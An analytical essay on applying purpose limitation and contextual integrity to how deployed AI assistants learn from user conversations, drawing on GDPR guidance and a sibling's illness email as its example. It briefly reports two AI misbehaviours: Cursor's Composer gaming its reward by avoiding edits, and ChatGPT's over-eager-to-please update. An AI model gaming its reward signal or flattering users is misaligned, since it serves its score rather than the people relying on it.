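# Purpose limitation as a constraint on what deployed AI models learn from their users

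## How deployed models learn from users and what a purpose limit would restrict

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, published by OpenAI, which runs the ChatGPT assistant, gives the example of a model guessing the word that follows "Instead of turning left, she turned". Training corrects the weights slightly after each guess, and over millions of sentences the guesses become good. Much of this training happens before the public can use the model, on text from the internet, material from business partners and answers that human trainers write.

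Once the model is in public use, people supply more data by using it. This user interaction data consists of the prompts they type, the replies they get, their ratings and follow-up messages, the files they upload, and whatever an assistant reads on their behalf, such as email. In continual learning from users, a company repeatedly updates a deployed system with this data, either by changing the model's weights or by adding to a stored memory.

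Purpose limitation comes from data protection law. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) quotes the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires organisations to process personal data "for specified purposes". Under Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since 2018, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Whether that rule should govern what a deployed model learns depends a good deal on what happens to a conversation after it ends.

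### From a conversation to a new release

The company first logs the exchange, and the user's settings affect how long it keeps the log. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google stores conversations with its Gemini assistant for 18 months by default, and for 72 hours if the user turns off the setting that saves activity. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, keeps chats for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days otherwise.

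Companies then select which conversations to train on. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and excludes business customers' data by default. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, however, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google has a similar arrangement. When a user who has switched off saved activity submits feedback, it includes the last 24 hours of her chats, including content from any apps she has connected. Companies also remove some personal details before training. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes cutting the link between a chat and the user's account, and filtering or obscuring sensitive data.

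Stored conversations need labels to show how a model's responses should improve. Google's reviewers judge whether a response was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one. Google keeps the chats they have read for up to three years, even if users delete their activity. Users also label responses by rating them, and software can infer labels from what users do next.

The most detailed public account of the training step is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with reward signals (whether they are correct, safe and liked by users), and shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In an April 2025 update, users' thumbs ratings were one of these signals. The candidate model then goes through automated tests, staff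 trials, safety checks and a comparison on a small number of users before general release. A company can also withdraw a release, as OpenAI did with the April update after it made ChatGPT too eager to please. Withdrawal restores the old weights but does not affect the logged conversations.

### How often this happens

Most continual learning from users happens through periodic retraining, rather than through small changes to the model after every conversation. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, or roughly one every ten weeks. The frequency in 2026 is harder to establish. In March 2026, OpenAI still described ChatGPT as improving through further training on people's conversations, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a timetable in its account of how it uses them.

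Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle for its programming model Composer that starts with billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions. The company turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, runs its tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. For an earlier model that suggests code as the user types, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next step, which it considered fast by the industry's standards. This speed affects how a purpose limit can be applied, because a person can check what each new batch of data is for when releases are ten weeks apart, but a company that releases every five hours has to decide that in advance and build the decision into the pipeline.

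It is also unclear how much of what users supply is used in training. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) states that developers typically discard the information in user interactions. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its own practice, though both could be partly right if companies log nearly everything and train on a small share of it. OpenAI does not publish the share it trains on.

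### Four ways a system can retain something

The simplest way for a model to learn from users is to train on text. It learns to predict the words of a conversation, or of a better answer that a reviewer wrote, and can pick up both facts and style. OpenAI says that a model keeps only adjusted weights, not copies of its training data. The company also removes duplicates from the data to reduce the risk that the model will repeat them, so evidently a model can sometimes reproduce a passage without storing a copy in the ordinary sense.

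Preference feedback works differently, because the training target is a judgement about an answer. A thumbs up is the simplest case. Kleine Buening and colleagues extract a judgement from the user's next message instead. Suppose someone asks for YES or NO only, the model replies with a full sentence, and the user complains. The method shows the same model the complaint and asks how probable each token of its original reply would now be. The learning signal for a token is

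log p(token | conversation, follow-up) − log p(token | conversation),

where both probabilities also take account of the tokens before it in the reply. If the complaint makes a token less likely, the difference is negative and training pushes that token down; if more likely, training pushes it up. The researchers applied this to 14,000 real conversations, with mostly favourable results on standard tests. For purpose limitation the interesting feature is that the model never practises writing the user's message. The message still shapes the weights, through its effect on the score of every token in the reply.

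Developers can also put what they learn into an adapter, a small set of added weights that they can train, switch on and remove separately from the base model. Adapters suit learning meant for one customer or one kind of task. Jackson and colleagues mention that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but they do not say whether these would use adapters.

Assistant memory does not change the model's weights. The system stores sentences about the user and adds them to the model's input in later conversations, along with the developer's instructions and the new question. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes memory this way. Users can often read and delete these memories, which nobody can do with a weight. But a memory about one part of a user's life can influence answers about another. On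 a test designed to provoke this fault, with memories in a plain list, it occurred in 56% of cases on average.

A change to the shared weights affects every user of the model, while a memory comes up again with the person it came from, possibly in a setting where she did not expect it.

### A reply to a brother

A woman connects a general assistant to her mailbox and asks it to draft a reply to her brother, who has written to her about his illness. The provider has declared that it uses data "to provide and improve our services". Google's stated purposes are, if anything, broader. They include providing, maintaining and improving its services and developing new ones, and all of them extend to the underlying models.

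Several things could outlast the exchange.

| Material | Route | What the system could retain | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brother's email | Training on text | His diagnosis and phrasing, or only a general sense of how people write about illness | The brother and anyone he mentions |
| The draft reply | Training on text, perhaps after a reviewer's correction | A pattern for letters to sick relatives, possibly with his details still in it | Both siblings |
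| Her thumbs up, or a request for a warmer tone | Preference feedback | A shift in how the model writes, for all users | The woman, and strangers who get the changed model |
| Her edits to many such drafts | An adapter | Her way of writing to her family | The woman and her correspondents |
| A note that her brother is ill | Assistant memory | A stored sentence that returns in later chats | The brother, under her account |

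The brother appears in most of the rows. He has no account with the provider and no settings to change, and he probably doesn't know that an assistant read his letter.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission oversees a number of the global technology companies on behalf of the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that several of them had planned to train models on data that agents extract from private messages, including mail of this kind. The regulator told them that this breaches the GDPR and obtained commitments not to do it. It also raised the position of third parties like the brother, and separately warned the companies about health data.

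Providers have different rules on training with data from connected accounts. Mistral AI's *Do you use my Connectors data for training?* rules out training on data from connected mailboxes on every plan, including free ones. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* excludes the raw content of connected sources unless it is copied directly into the conversation. OpenAI does not train its general models on data directly from a connected Gmail account, with three exceptions: conversations the user submits as feedback, material she pastes in or uploads, and material that ChatGPT includes in its response. The last exception is broad here because a decent reply to a sick brother will mention that he is sick. If she has switched off model improvement, OpenAI excludes the mailbox data even when it appears in the chat. It is unclear what happens if she opts out and then clicks thumbs up,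 because another OpenAI rule says that a rating can bring in the entire conversation.

Google goes further for US subscribers who connect Gmail to AI Mode, the conversational form of its search engine. It trains on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that its systems draw from emails to answer a question, though not directly on the inbox. Google acknowledges that the "summary" of a short email may be the email itself, so a three-line message from the brother could enter training whole.

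### Three things a purpose can restrict

A declared purpose could limit which data enter training, what the training changes in the model, or what anyone does with the trained model. People often treat these limits as one, but a provider can fully satisfy one while ignoring the other two.

The commitments that the Data Protection Commission obtained concern which data enters training. If the woman's provider honours such a commitment and keeps every private message out, it may still train on her rating of the draft, and that could change more than how the model drafts letters. Cursor ran into a small version of this problem. Jackson and colleagues recount that part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code. The model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it did not write could not lower its reward. Cursor had to correct the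 reward even though it was using the intended data for the intended purpose.

A limit on change would require the provider to show, before release, that training on mailbox exchanges improved email drafting and changed little else. It would not restrict which exchanges the improvement came from, so the brother's letter might be the source. It also would not restrict how the improvement is used. A model that writes more gently to people who are ill could help a hospital answer its patients, but it could also help a company sell them supplements.

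Providers often state publicly that they limit how they use data. OpenAI says that it does not use training data to build profiles of individuals, contact them or personalise advertising to them, and Anthropic makes much the same promise. Either company could keep that promise and still have the brother's diagnosis in its training set. It is also impossible to tell from the data alone what it is used for. Anthropic may train models for its safeguards team on conversations that trigger a safety review, so the same conversation can be used to improve an assistant or to train a system that detects misuse.

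### The question in two forms

Under the strong form of the proposal, a deployed system should learn from users only for purposes the provider declared in advance. The weak form also allows learning for purposes compatible with the declared ones. This is closer to the GDPR, which includes a compatibility test in Article 6(4).

The strong and weak forms give different results for the woman's exchange only if the provider's declared purpose is fairly precise. If the provider had declared that it would use mailbox exchanges to improve email drafting, the strong form would forbid it to train a fraud filter on them. The weak form might permit the filter, on the argument that people who let an assistant into their mailbox would expect protection against fraud, but it would presumably still forbid a model that scores applicants for health insurance. A declared purpose of "to provide and improve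 our services", however, would already cover the fraud filter, and arguably the scoring model too if the provider sells insurance. A strict rule with a vague declaration can therefore permit more than a lenient rule with a narrow one, so the choice between the two forms matters little until someone decides how specific a declared purpose has to be.

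## What contextual integrity says about training on conversations

A rule about declared purposes needs some account of which purposes are acceptable. Many privacy scholars look for one in contextual integrity, the theory that people have privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the social context it came from. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed it to explain what is wrong with watching people in public. Older theories had trouble with street cameras and shopper cards, which mostly record things that were never secret. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that each setting has its own norms about what others may learn there and whom they may tell. For example, a doctor may know a patient's diagnosis but an employer may not, even if many of the patient's neighbors already know it. She built on the work of the political philosopher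 Michael Walzer, who divided social life into spheres with different rules for distributing goods.

### The parameters and the test

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines a norm about information by five parameters. The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient receives it. The information type might be symptoms, grades or a salary. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent, for payment or under a warrant. An analyst has to specify all five, because changing any one can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For example, one company recording what is in someone's trolley ten times is different from ten shoppers each glimpsing it.

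In contextual integrity, consent is only one possible transmission principle. The theory therefore differs from the common view that privacy is control over one's own information, and the difference matters a good deal for people like the brother, whom nobody asked for consent.

Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010) sets out how to judge a new practice. The analyst describes the practice as a flow of information, identifies its context and compares the flow with the norms already in force there. Any change in the actors, the information type or the transmission principle counts as a prima facie violation. A defender of the new practice can overcome this presumption by showing that the practice is morally better than what it replaces.

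Showing that takes three kinds of argument. The analyst considers who gains and who loses, then general values such as fairness and freedom, and then whether the flow serves the purposes of the context itself. The last step is the distinctive one, and Nissenbaum conceded in 2019 that she had not stressed it enough before. Medical confidentiality, for example, serves the purpose of medicine because patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms other people's health as well as their own. The same reasoning can favour disclosure, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease to the health authorities to protect public health, even against the patient's wishes.

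### The brother's letter, twice

When a woman asks an assistant to answer a message from her sick brother, she intends one flow of information. If the provider then trains on the exchange, it creates a second flow, which she may not know about. An assessment of either flow should start from the norm under which her brother wrote to her.

| Parameter | His letter to her | To the assistant, for a draft | Into a model that serves everyone |
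|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The brother | The brother | The brother |
| Sender | The brother | His sister | The provider, from its logs |
| Recipient | His sister | The provider's system, working for her | Developers and reviewers, and possibly any user of the model |
| Information type | News of an illness, told to family | The same | The letter as a training example, and whatever the model retains or infers from it |
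| Transmission principle | In confidence | On her instruction, for one task | Under terms that she accepted, with no practical way to take it back |

The drafting flow changes the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle, so it is a prima facie violation, though a less serious one than that term suggests. People have always asked a husband or a friend how to answer a difficult letter, and the norms of family life allow this if the helper keeps quiet afterwards. The woman gets help, her brother probably gets a kinder reply, and looking after one another is a large part of what families are for. He might value a letter from a machine less, which would be a real loss to the family, though it concerns sincerity more than privacy. On balance, the flow is acceptable as long as the provider does nothing else with the letter.

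The training flow changes everything except the subject, and it is harder to justify. The company gets a better product and strangers get better letters, but the brother gets almost nothing, bears the risk that the model will one day reproduce a detail, and cannot refuse. Training could also work against the purposes of the context. If people came to expect that family letters end up in training sets, some would presumably write less frankly, much as the nervous patients are less frank with their doctors. Surveys of users offer some evidence on how many would.

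Contextual integrity also gives some support to training on conversations, because a model that helps many people write to sick relatives serves family life as well as the provider's revenue. But a defender of training would need to show that the improvement required this letter, when the provider could have used letters from volunteers or paid its trainers to write some.

A doctor may report an infectious patient without the patient's consent, so the brother's lack of consent is not enough to show that training on his letter is wrong. But the doctor's report is justified because it goes to a few officials for a medical purpose, and no similar justification covers a letter that passes from a family into a commercial model. His sister's consent does not provide one, because he wrote to her in confidence. A friend who has heard about someone's troubled marriage does not become free to repeat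 it by accepting a company's terms. The opt-out setting in her account therefore gives the choice to the wrong person, or at least to only one of the two people who should have it.

### Declared purposes and contextual norms

Purpose limitation and contextual integrity are both meant to keep information where it belongs, but they differ on who decides where that is. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, addressed this difference in response to the Obama White House's proposal for a consumer right to "respect for context", which was modelled on older principles that organisations should specify their purposes and keep to them. She objected that such principles have no content until someone specifies the purpose, and that the organisation collecting the data is the one that does so.

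The telecoms company AT&T asked to describe uses of data in broad categories such as "for marketing purposes". TRUSTe, which certifies companies' privacy practices, wanted companies to keep defining purposes to suit their business models. Nissenbaum argued that if context means business model, respect for context leaves companies free to do as they like. She proposed that context should instead mean a social domain, such as health care, education or family life, whose norms a company did not set and cannot change by updating its terms.

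A use can be declared and still be inappropriate. Suppose a provider announces, prominently and in plain words, that it will train on conversations about illness to build a model that predicts which users are frightened enough to overpay for supplements. This use would be inappropriate however clearly the provider announced it, because it uses information against the people who disclosed it to get help.

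Training can also serve a purpose the provider never declared and still respect the norms under which people shared the information. Suppose that the provider has declared only that it uses mailbox exchanges to improve drafting, and then discovers that its assistant occasionally addresses a reply to the wrong person, so that news of a brother's illness goes to a colleague. It trains on those exchanges so that the assistant will check the recipient. This protects the norm under which the brother wrote, and few correspondents would object if the provider used the material only for that task. American telephone law is a precedent. It forbids phone companies to listen in on customers at random except for mechanical or service quality checks, and Nissenbaum praises this as a compromise that kept the network working without making people afraid to talk on it.

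The strong form of purpose limitation would forbid the repair, while the weak form would probably allow it as a compatible use, which favors the weak form. This is also a reason for some caution about contextual norms, because a company with worse motives would likewise describe its undeclared training as a repair that everyone would want. Outsiders can at least check a company's conduct against a declaration. It seems best to treat the declaration as a record of the company's commitments, and to use the contextual norm to judge whether the company should have been allowed to make them.

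The GDPR requires purposes to be legitimate as well as explicit, and its compatibility test leaves some room for context, so it would be unfair to treat it as mere form-filling. Nissenbaum herself acknowledged that European regulators were trying to put substance into the principle. Her criticism applies with more force to the American practice of notice and consent, under which a company may do nearly anything it has disclosed. Nissenbaum (2011) argued in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that this practice assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Someone clicking through an assistant's terms would have to foresee what a later model might learn from letters she has not yet received.

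None of the theory's five parameters describes what the recipient does with the information, which purpose limitation does cover. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for use, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded", partly because one company can obtain another's data by buying that company. As it stands, the theory bears most directly on which data enter training. With a use parameter, it would also cover what the trained model is for. Neither version covers how training changes the model's behaviour.

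### An assistant with no single context

People use the same assistant to write to relatives, debug code, understand a blood test and complain about their boss. If privacy depends on the norms of a context, a general-purpose assistant may seem to have no such norms.

The reply is that each conversation brings its own norms, and the assistant is not a context in itself. Nissenbaum had already rejected the idea that a technical platform defines a context. A doctor owes a patient the same confidentiality on the telephone as in person, and a fitness tracker and a taxi app have different duties although both run on a phone. When Google built a social network, Buzz, on top of people's email accounts, users were outraged that it treated email as a single context, because they used email for many unrelated parts of their lives. On this view, the norms for a family letter about health still apply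 to the brother's letter when an assistant reads it.

This works well in principle but less well in a training pipeline. A provider would have to sort conversations by context before training on them, which requires a person or a program to read them closely, and many conversations belong to several contexts at once. Sorting them also does not keep what the model learns from each context separate. If the provider trains one set of weights on all the conversations, something learned from family letters can appear in a reply to a customer.

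Users disagree even about who the recipient is. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Participants judged the same disclosure against two recipients, an attentive listener that would not judge them and a company that holds data, and applied opposite norms to them. Whether they disclosed more to an AI than to people depended on which recipient they had in mind. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that a user's willingness to confide in an assistant is poor evidence that she accepts the company as a recipient. In the researchers' analysis, stored memory made matters worse because it made what users said for one task persist everywhere.

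### Unsettled norms and the status quo

Another worry is that nobody yet knows the norms for talking to an AI. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, argues that the theory can judge a technology that overturns the norms and values of its own context only in retrospect. When a practice is new, analysts borrow norms from something similar, and their choice of comparison largely determines the result. Nissenbaum compared web search with the library, where librarians keep readers' borrowing records confidential, and concluded that search companies should do the same. If she had compared it with newspapers or television, which are also public stores of information, she might have found nothing to object to. Even using the library as the comparison, an analyst writing after the September 2001 attacks could have taken the norm from the USA Patriot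 Act, which let the government see the records.

People can easily do the same with assistants by choosing the comparison that suits them. If talking to an assistant is like confiding in a secretary, training on the conversation is a betrayal. A provider will naturally prefer to compare it to ringing a customer helpline, where callers have heard for decades that the company may record them for training purposes.

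Nissenbaum's partial answer is that the evaluation does not need a precedent. An analyst can map the flow and evaluate it directly against interests, values and the ends of the context. Prégent replies that this solves less than it appears to, because a bad comparison may keep anyone from flagging the practice in the first place, and a sufficiently disruptive technology unsettles the values as well as the norms.

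The objection seems strong for conversations in which people tell an assistant things they would tell nobody else, because such conversations have no obvious predecessor. It is much weaker for the mailbox. Siblings have long written to each other, and the arrival of an assistant has not made it unclear what a sick man expects when he writes to his sister. Prégent accepts that analysts can judge virtual assistants entering health care by the norms that already existed there, and the same should go for assistants entering a family's correspondence. This suggests that the theory gives firmer guidance about third parties than about users.

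Critics object that the presumption in favor of existing norms may block useful new practices and may protect bad habits. Nissenbaum admitted in her book that the first stage of her test is "inherently conservative", and the later stages are meant to let good new practices through. She starts with the status quo because an established norm usually represents a settlement among competing interests. She concedes that it may instead represent what the powerful wanted, and hopes that the evaluation will expose such cases.

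The more serious danger is that if providers train on conversations for long enough, the practice will become established and gain the presumption that favors the status quo. Nissenbaum saw this danger in Mark Zuckerberg's statement that Facebook had changed privacy norms by changing what people shared. She answers that what a system makes possible does not determine what is right. That is true, but it leaves open when a habit becomes a norm.

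In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Diamantis predicts that the theory would fail in court for reasons like these. He expects that neutral judges who applied it sincerely would tend to side with companies. Almost every step leaves room for argument, including which context to compare, which norm prevails there and whether a breach serves some worthwhile end, and a company that litigates often can pay for better arguments than an aggrieved individual can. This is a forecast, since no court has adopted the theory as its rule, and he does not claim that any rival would do better. Still, it counts in favour of declared purposes as a legal instrument, because a judge can compare a declaration with what the company did without first deciding what purpose a social context such as the family serves.

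### Weights that carry no message

The objection most specific to machine learning is that training doesn't send information to anyone. The provider adjusts a few billion parameters, and a stranger who later uses the model gets a more gently worded reply, not the brother's diagnosis. If privacy concerns flows of information, perhaps training involves no flow to judge.

Several information flows happen before any weight changes. The provider copies the letter from the service that drafted the reply into a store of training data, where a reviewer may read it. These are ordinary transfers to new recipients. If the model ever reproduces a passage of the letter, the information reaches a stranger indirectly.

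Inference is less straightforward. Nissenbaum describes a "data food chain", in which analysts derive more revealing information from less revealing data. The American retailer Target, for example, worked out from purchase records which customers were pregnant. Nissenbaum rejects the argument, often made by companies, that if they held the purchase records legitimately, they hold the conclusion legitimately too. She gives the example of a fertiliser bomb, whose ingredients are harmless on a farm. Analysts have to judge the derived information and its use separately from the data it came from. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of letters might learn to recognise early signs of depression in a user's phrasing. Permission to use each letter would not by itself entitle the provider to draw this conclusion about somebody else.

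*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) combines the theory with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical bound on how much one person's data can change the outcome of training. In this approach, the social context should guide how tight the bound is, and the theory can then cover flows that pass through a trained model. This fits the brother's case quite well, because it replaces the question of whether his letter "flowed" with the question of how much the model could reveal about him. But a bound cannot show that his letter belonged in the training set.

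Contextual integrity does not fully cover user ratings. Nissenbaum calls raw signals such as mouse clicks "data primitives" and admits that they escape privacy norms, because norms attach to things that people understand, and a click means almost nothing by itself. She would put the burden on companies to show that what they compute from such signals does no harm. A thumbs up means much more when the company collects the whole conversation with it, as OpenAI can. Once the rating is separated from the conversation and pooled with a million others, it reveals nothing about the person who clicked, but it may still help make the model more flattering to everyone. Any reason to limit that kind of learning has to come from something other than a theory of privacy.

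### How language-model researchers have used the theory

Computer scientists have readily adopted contextual integrity, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) criticize the results. In *Position*, they examined nine papers that apply the theory to language models and checked each against four tenets from Nissenbaum: privacy is appropriate flow, appropriate flows conform to norms, a flow has five parameters, and analysts must test whether the norms themselves are legitimate.

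Seven of the nine specified all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow. The others used the theory's vocabulary to measure something else, such as leaks of sensitive data or breaches of regulations. None based its judgements on actual social norms or mentioned the evaluative test.

The researchers mostly used statutes or survey answers in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reject both. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy, and patients may dislike it when doctors report diseases even though the practice serves public health. A model's answer about whether a flow is appropriate can also change when the experimenter rewords the question or reorders the options, and none of the nine papers controlled for this. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not dismiss the earlier work, but they want researchers to stop presenting it as a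 test of privacy in Nissenbaum's sense.

All nine papers study language models in use, either as chatbots or as agents that carry out tasks. A good result in either setting would not be evidence that the provider may train on the conversation afterwards. In the earliest work in this line that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu cite, Brown and colleagues (2022) asked what it would take for a language model to preserve privacy. If the four tenets are right, the answer depends partly on factors outside the model, including how the provider obtained its text and whether the people in it could have expected that use.

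Shvartzshnaider and Duddu recommend that researchers, officials and industry work out the norms together and examine each new flow on its merits. Nissenbaum would add people who know the context, since a nurse or a teacher understands its roles and duties better than a privacy specialist does. This deliberation is faithful to the theory but very slow. At a release pace like Cursor's, the group would have to deliberate beforehand and give the engineers a rule specific enough to apply on their own.

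## What the GDPR's purpose rule requires when user data train a model

The GDPR leaves each organisation to write such a rule for itself. Article 5(1)(b) requires the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) to state its purposes when it collects the data.

### How specific a purpose has to be

European regulators gave their fullest guidance on purpose limitation in Opinion 03/2013, by the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The Working Party wanted controllers to describe a purpose in enough detail that others could tell which processing it covers. It said that descriptions such as "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" usually fail unless the controller adds detail.

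"To provide and improve our services" is so close to the first of these that it should fail too. "Training AI" is slightly better because it warns people that their words may end up in a model, but it names a technique rather than a purpose. A company can train AI to draft letters, catch fraud or price insurance, and a user who knows only that training happens cannot tell which of these she is contributing to.

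The Working Party required less detail from some controllers than from others, so a local shop can say less than a retailer that analyses purchases across Europe. Controllers may also group related operations under an overall purpose, as long as they do not use it to cover operations that are only remotely related. "Improving our services" could therefore serve as a heading if the provider listed under it what it improves and with which material. The opinion does not bind courts, and it interprets the directive that preceded the GDPR. But the wording of the purpose rule hardly changed, and the EDPB still relied on the opinion in 2024.

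A purpose also has to be explicit, which raises the question of who must be told about it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, give the example of a developer that takes messages from a closed group of 5,000 people and can see their names and email addresses. The developer must inform each of them. Similarly, when a woman asks an assistant to answer her sick brother's email, the email contains his address. A provider with millions of mailboxes would no doubt argue that informing each person would take disproportionate effort, which the GDPR accepts as an exception in some cases, and would instead publish a general notice that the brother is unlikely to read.

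### General-purpose models

Under guidance published in 2024 by the French regulator, the CNIL, a developer whose model has no settled use may instead describe the type of model and the capabilities the developer can foresee. This addresses the objection from developers of general-purpose models that they cannot know in advance what people will do with them. The CNIL accepts a description such as a large language model that answers questions, writes text and code, translates and summarises, but considers "the development of a generative AI model" too vague. It also recommends naming the riskiest foreseeable capabilities and any functions the developer has ruled out.

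Developers can meet this standard fairly easily, but it does little to limit an assistant, because almost any conversation is useful for training a model that answers questions and writes text. The standard also describes what a model can do rather than what it is used for, and a model that can summarise a letter about an illness can do so for a sister or for an insurer.

The EDPB took a similar position in Opinion 28/2024, telling national authorities to expect some detail about a model's type and expected functions, and about whether the developer plans to keep it in-house or sell it. Even when the final use is undecided, the developer usually knows something about how it will deploy the model. But the opinion expressly leaves out the compatibility test. The scraping guidelines have a single paragraph on purpose limitation, which restates the rule and refers to the opinion, and they exclude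 data that an organisation already holds. Neither document therefore explains how the compatibility test applies to a provider that trains on its own users' conversations.

National regulators also seem to concentrate on questions other than purpose limitation. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of supervising AI projects in Ireland. Its observations on AI have separate sections for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for purpose limitation.

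The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was more definite. Its 2024 consultation on generative AI treated developing a model and developing an application based on it as different purposes, each needing its own description. This would stop a company from using one broad declaration to cover everything from data collection to the finished product. The distinction fits less well when a system learns continually, because the same conversation is both a use of one version and training data for the next. The provider would have to tell the woman about both purposes before she connects her mailbox.

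British law has since moved towards fixed categories. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lists further uses that count as compatible, such as detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people, but does not list improving a commercial AI model. In October 2026 the Information Commission, the ICO's successor, published expectations for developers of generative AI. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, finds them broadly in line with the EDPB's guidance but notes differences in practical detail, documentation and sensitive data.

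### The compatibility test on the mailbox

Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether an undeclared purpose is compatible with the declared one. The list is not exhaustive, and the factors have no set weights. The provider can skip the test if the person consents to the new use, or if a law that meets certain conditions allows it. Suppose a provider collected the exchange about the brother's illness only to draft the reply, and now wants to train its general model on it.

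The first factor in the test is the link between the two purposes. Drafting an email reply and improving future replies are fairly close purposes. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a company may reuse customer data to test its systems and fix errors if the link is close enough. But a general model also writes code and answers tax questions, and the link weakens as the improvements move further from email.

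The provider must then consider the context of collection, especially its relationship with the people concerned. The woman is a customer and may expect some learning from her corrections, but her brother has no relationship with the provider. In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB does not assume that people always expect developers to take even public posts, and it considers that someone who posts on a platform that blocks and forbids scraping cannot reasonably expect it. The lack of a reasonable expectation is much clearer for a private letter. Here the legal test comes close to contextual integrity, although it depends more on the brother's relationship with the provider than on the confidence between him and his sister.

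The nature of the data also counts heavily against training. Information about a person's illness is health data, one of the special categories that Article 9 protects. Even if training were compatible with the original purpose, the provider would also need one of the exceptions in Article 9, and legitimate interest is not one of them.

The consequences factor requires the provider to consider how training could affect the siblings. The model might reproduce a detail of the illness, which is unlikely but could be serious for the brother. If he later asked the provider to delete the detail, it would have difficulty doing so. The EDPB accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. This factor covers only the people in the data, so the test has no obvious place for effects on strangers who get a more flattering model because of pooled ratings.

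The last factor is safeguards, such as encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The provider could remove the brother's details, or discard his letter and learn only from the woman's edits to the draft. According to the Working Party, safeguards can compensate for some weaknesses in the other factors, but not all.

Training the drafting tool on her edits, with personal details removed, probably passes the test. Training it to detect when a reply is about to go to the wrong recipient probably passes too, provided that the company uses the material for nothing else. Training a general model on the letter itself probably fails. Training a model that scores applicants for health insurance fails on almost every factor, and encrypting the data would not make it pass.

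A provider can avoid the compatibility test, however, by declaring training as a purpose before it collects the conversation, because training is then an original purpose. In practice the test matters most for data that companies collected before they thought of training on it, and for uses they would rather not declare.

### Research and statistics

Under an exception in Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific or historical research, statistics, or archiving in the public interest automatically counts as compatible with the original purpose, as long as the controller adopts suitable safeguards.

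All model training is statistics in a loose sense, but the GDPR's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) define statistics more narrowly. The result must be aggregate data, and the controller may not use the result or the underlying data to support decisions about a particular person. The Working Party made a similar distinction for big data. It was fairly relaxed about companies looking for general trends if they kept that work separate from decisions about individuals, but it wanted opt-in consent in almost every case where companies analysed people in order to treat them differently.

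Assistant memory is clearly on the wrong side of this line, because it exists to treat one user differently from others. A change in shared weights that comes from a million pooled ratings is more plausibly statistical. But in Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, in which case the result would not be aggregate data.

Companies may find the research exception more attractive. In April 2026 the EDPB (2026) announced draft guidelines with six factors for recognising scientific research. One is whether the work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways. Stephenson Harwood's *The European Data Protection Board releases new guidelines* explains that profit-making research can qualify, but internal analytics purely for marketing or product promotion cannot. The law firm Pearl Cohen adds that a controller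 whose project qualifies can skip the compatibility test, but must still check that its original legal basis suits the new processing.

The draft does not settle whether training a large general-purpose model is research. Manab (2026) raised this question in a comment to the EDPB and called such training the most consequential and contested application of the research rules. Routine retraining of a commercial assistant seems unlikely to count as research, since it aims to improve a product and the company seldom publishes what it learned from the conversations. A published study of how patients describe their symptoms to an assistant would have a much stronger case, even if it used the same conversations.

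### What purpose limitation is not

A specified purpose and a legal basis are separate requirements, though companies often answer questions about purpose by naming their legal basis. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026) explain that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires both.

| Rule | What it asks | The brother's letter |
|---|---|---|
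| Purpose limitation, Article 5(1)(b) | What did the provider collect this for, and does the new use fit? | It collected the letter to draft a reply, and general training probably does not fit |
| Legal basis, Article 6(1) | What entitles the provider to process it at all? | Legitimate interest at best, since his sister cannot consent for him |
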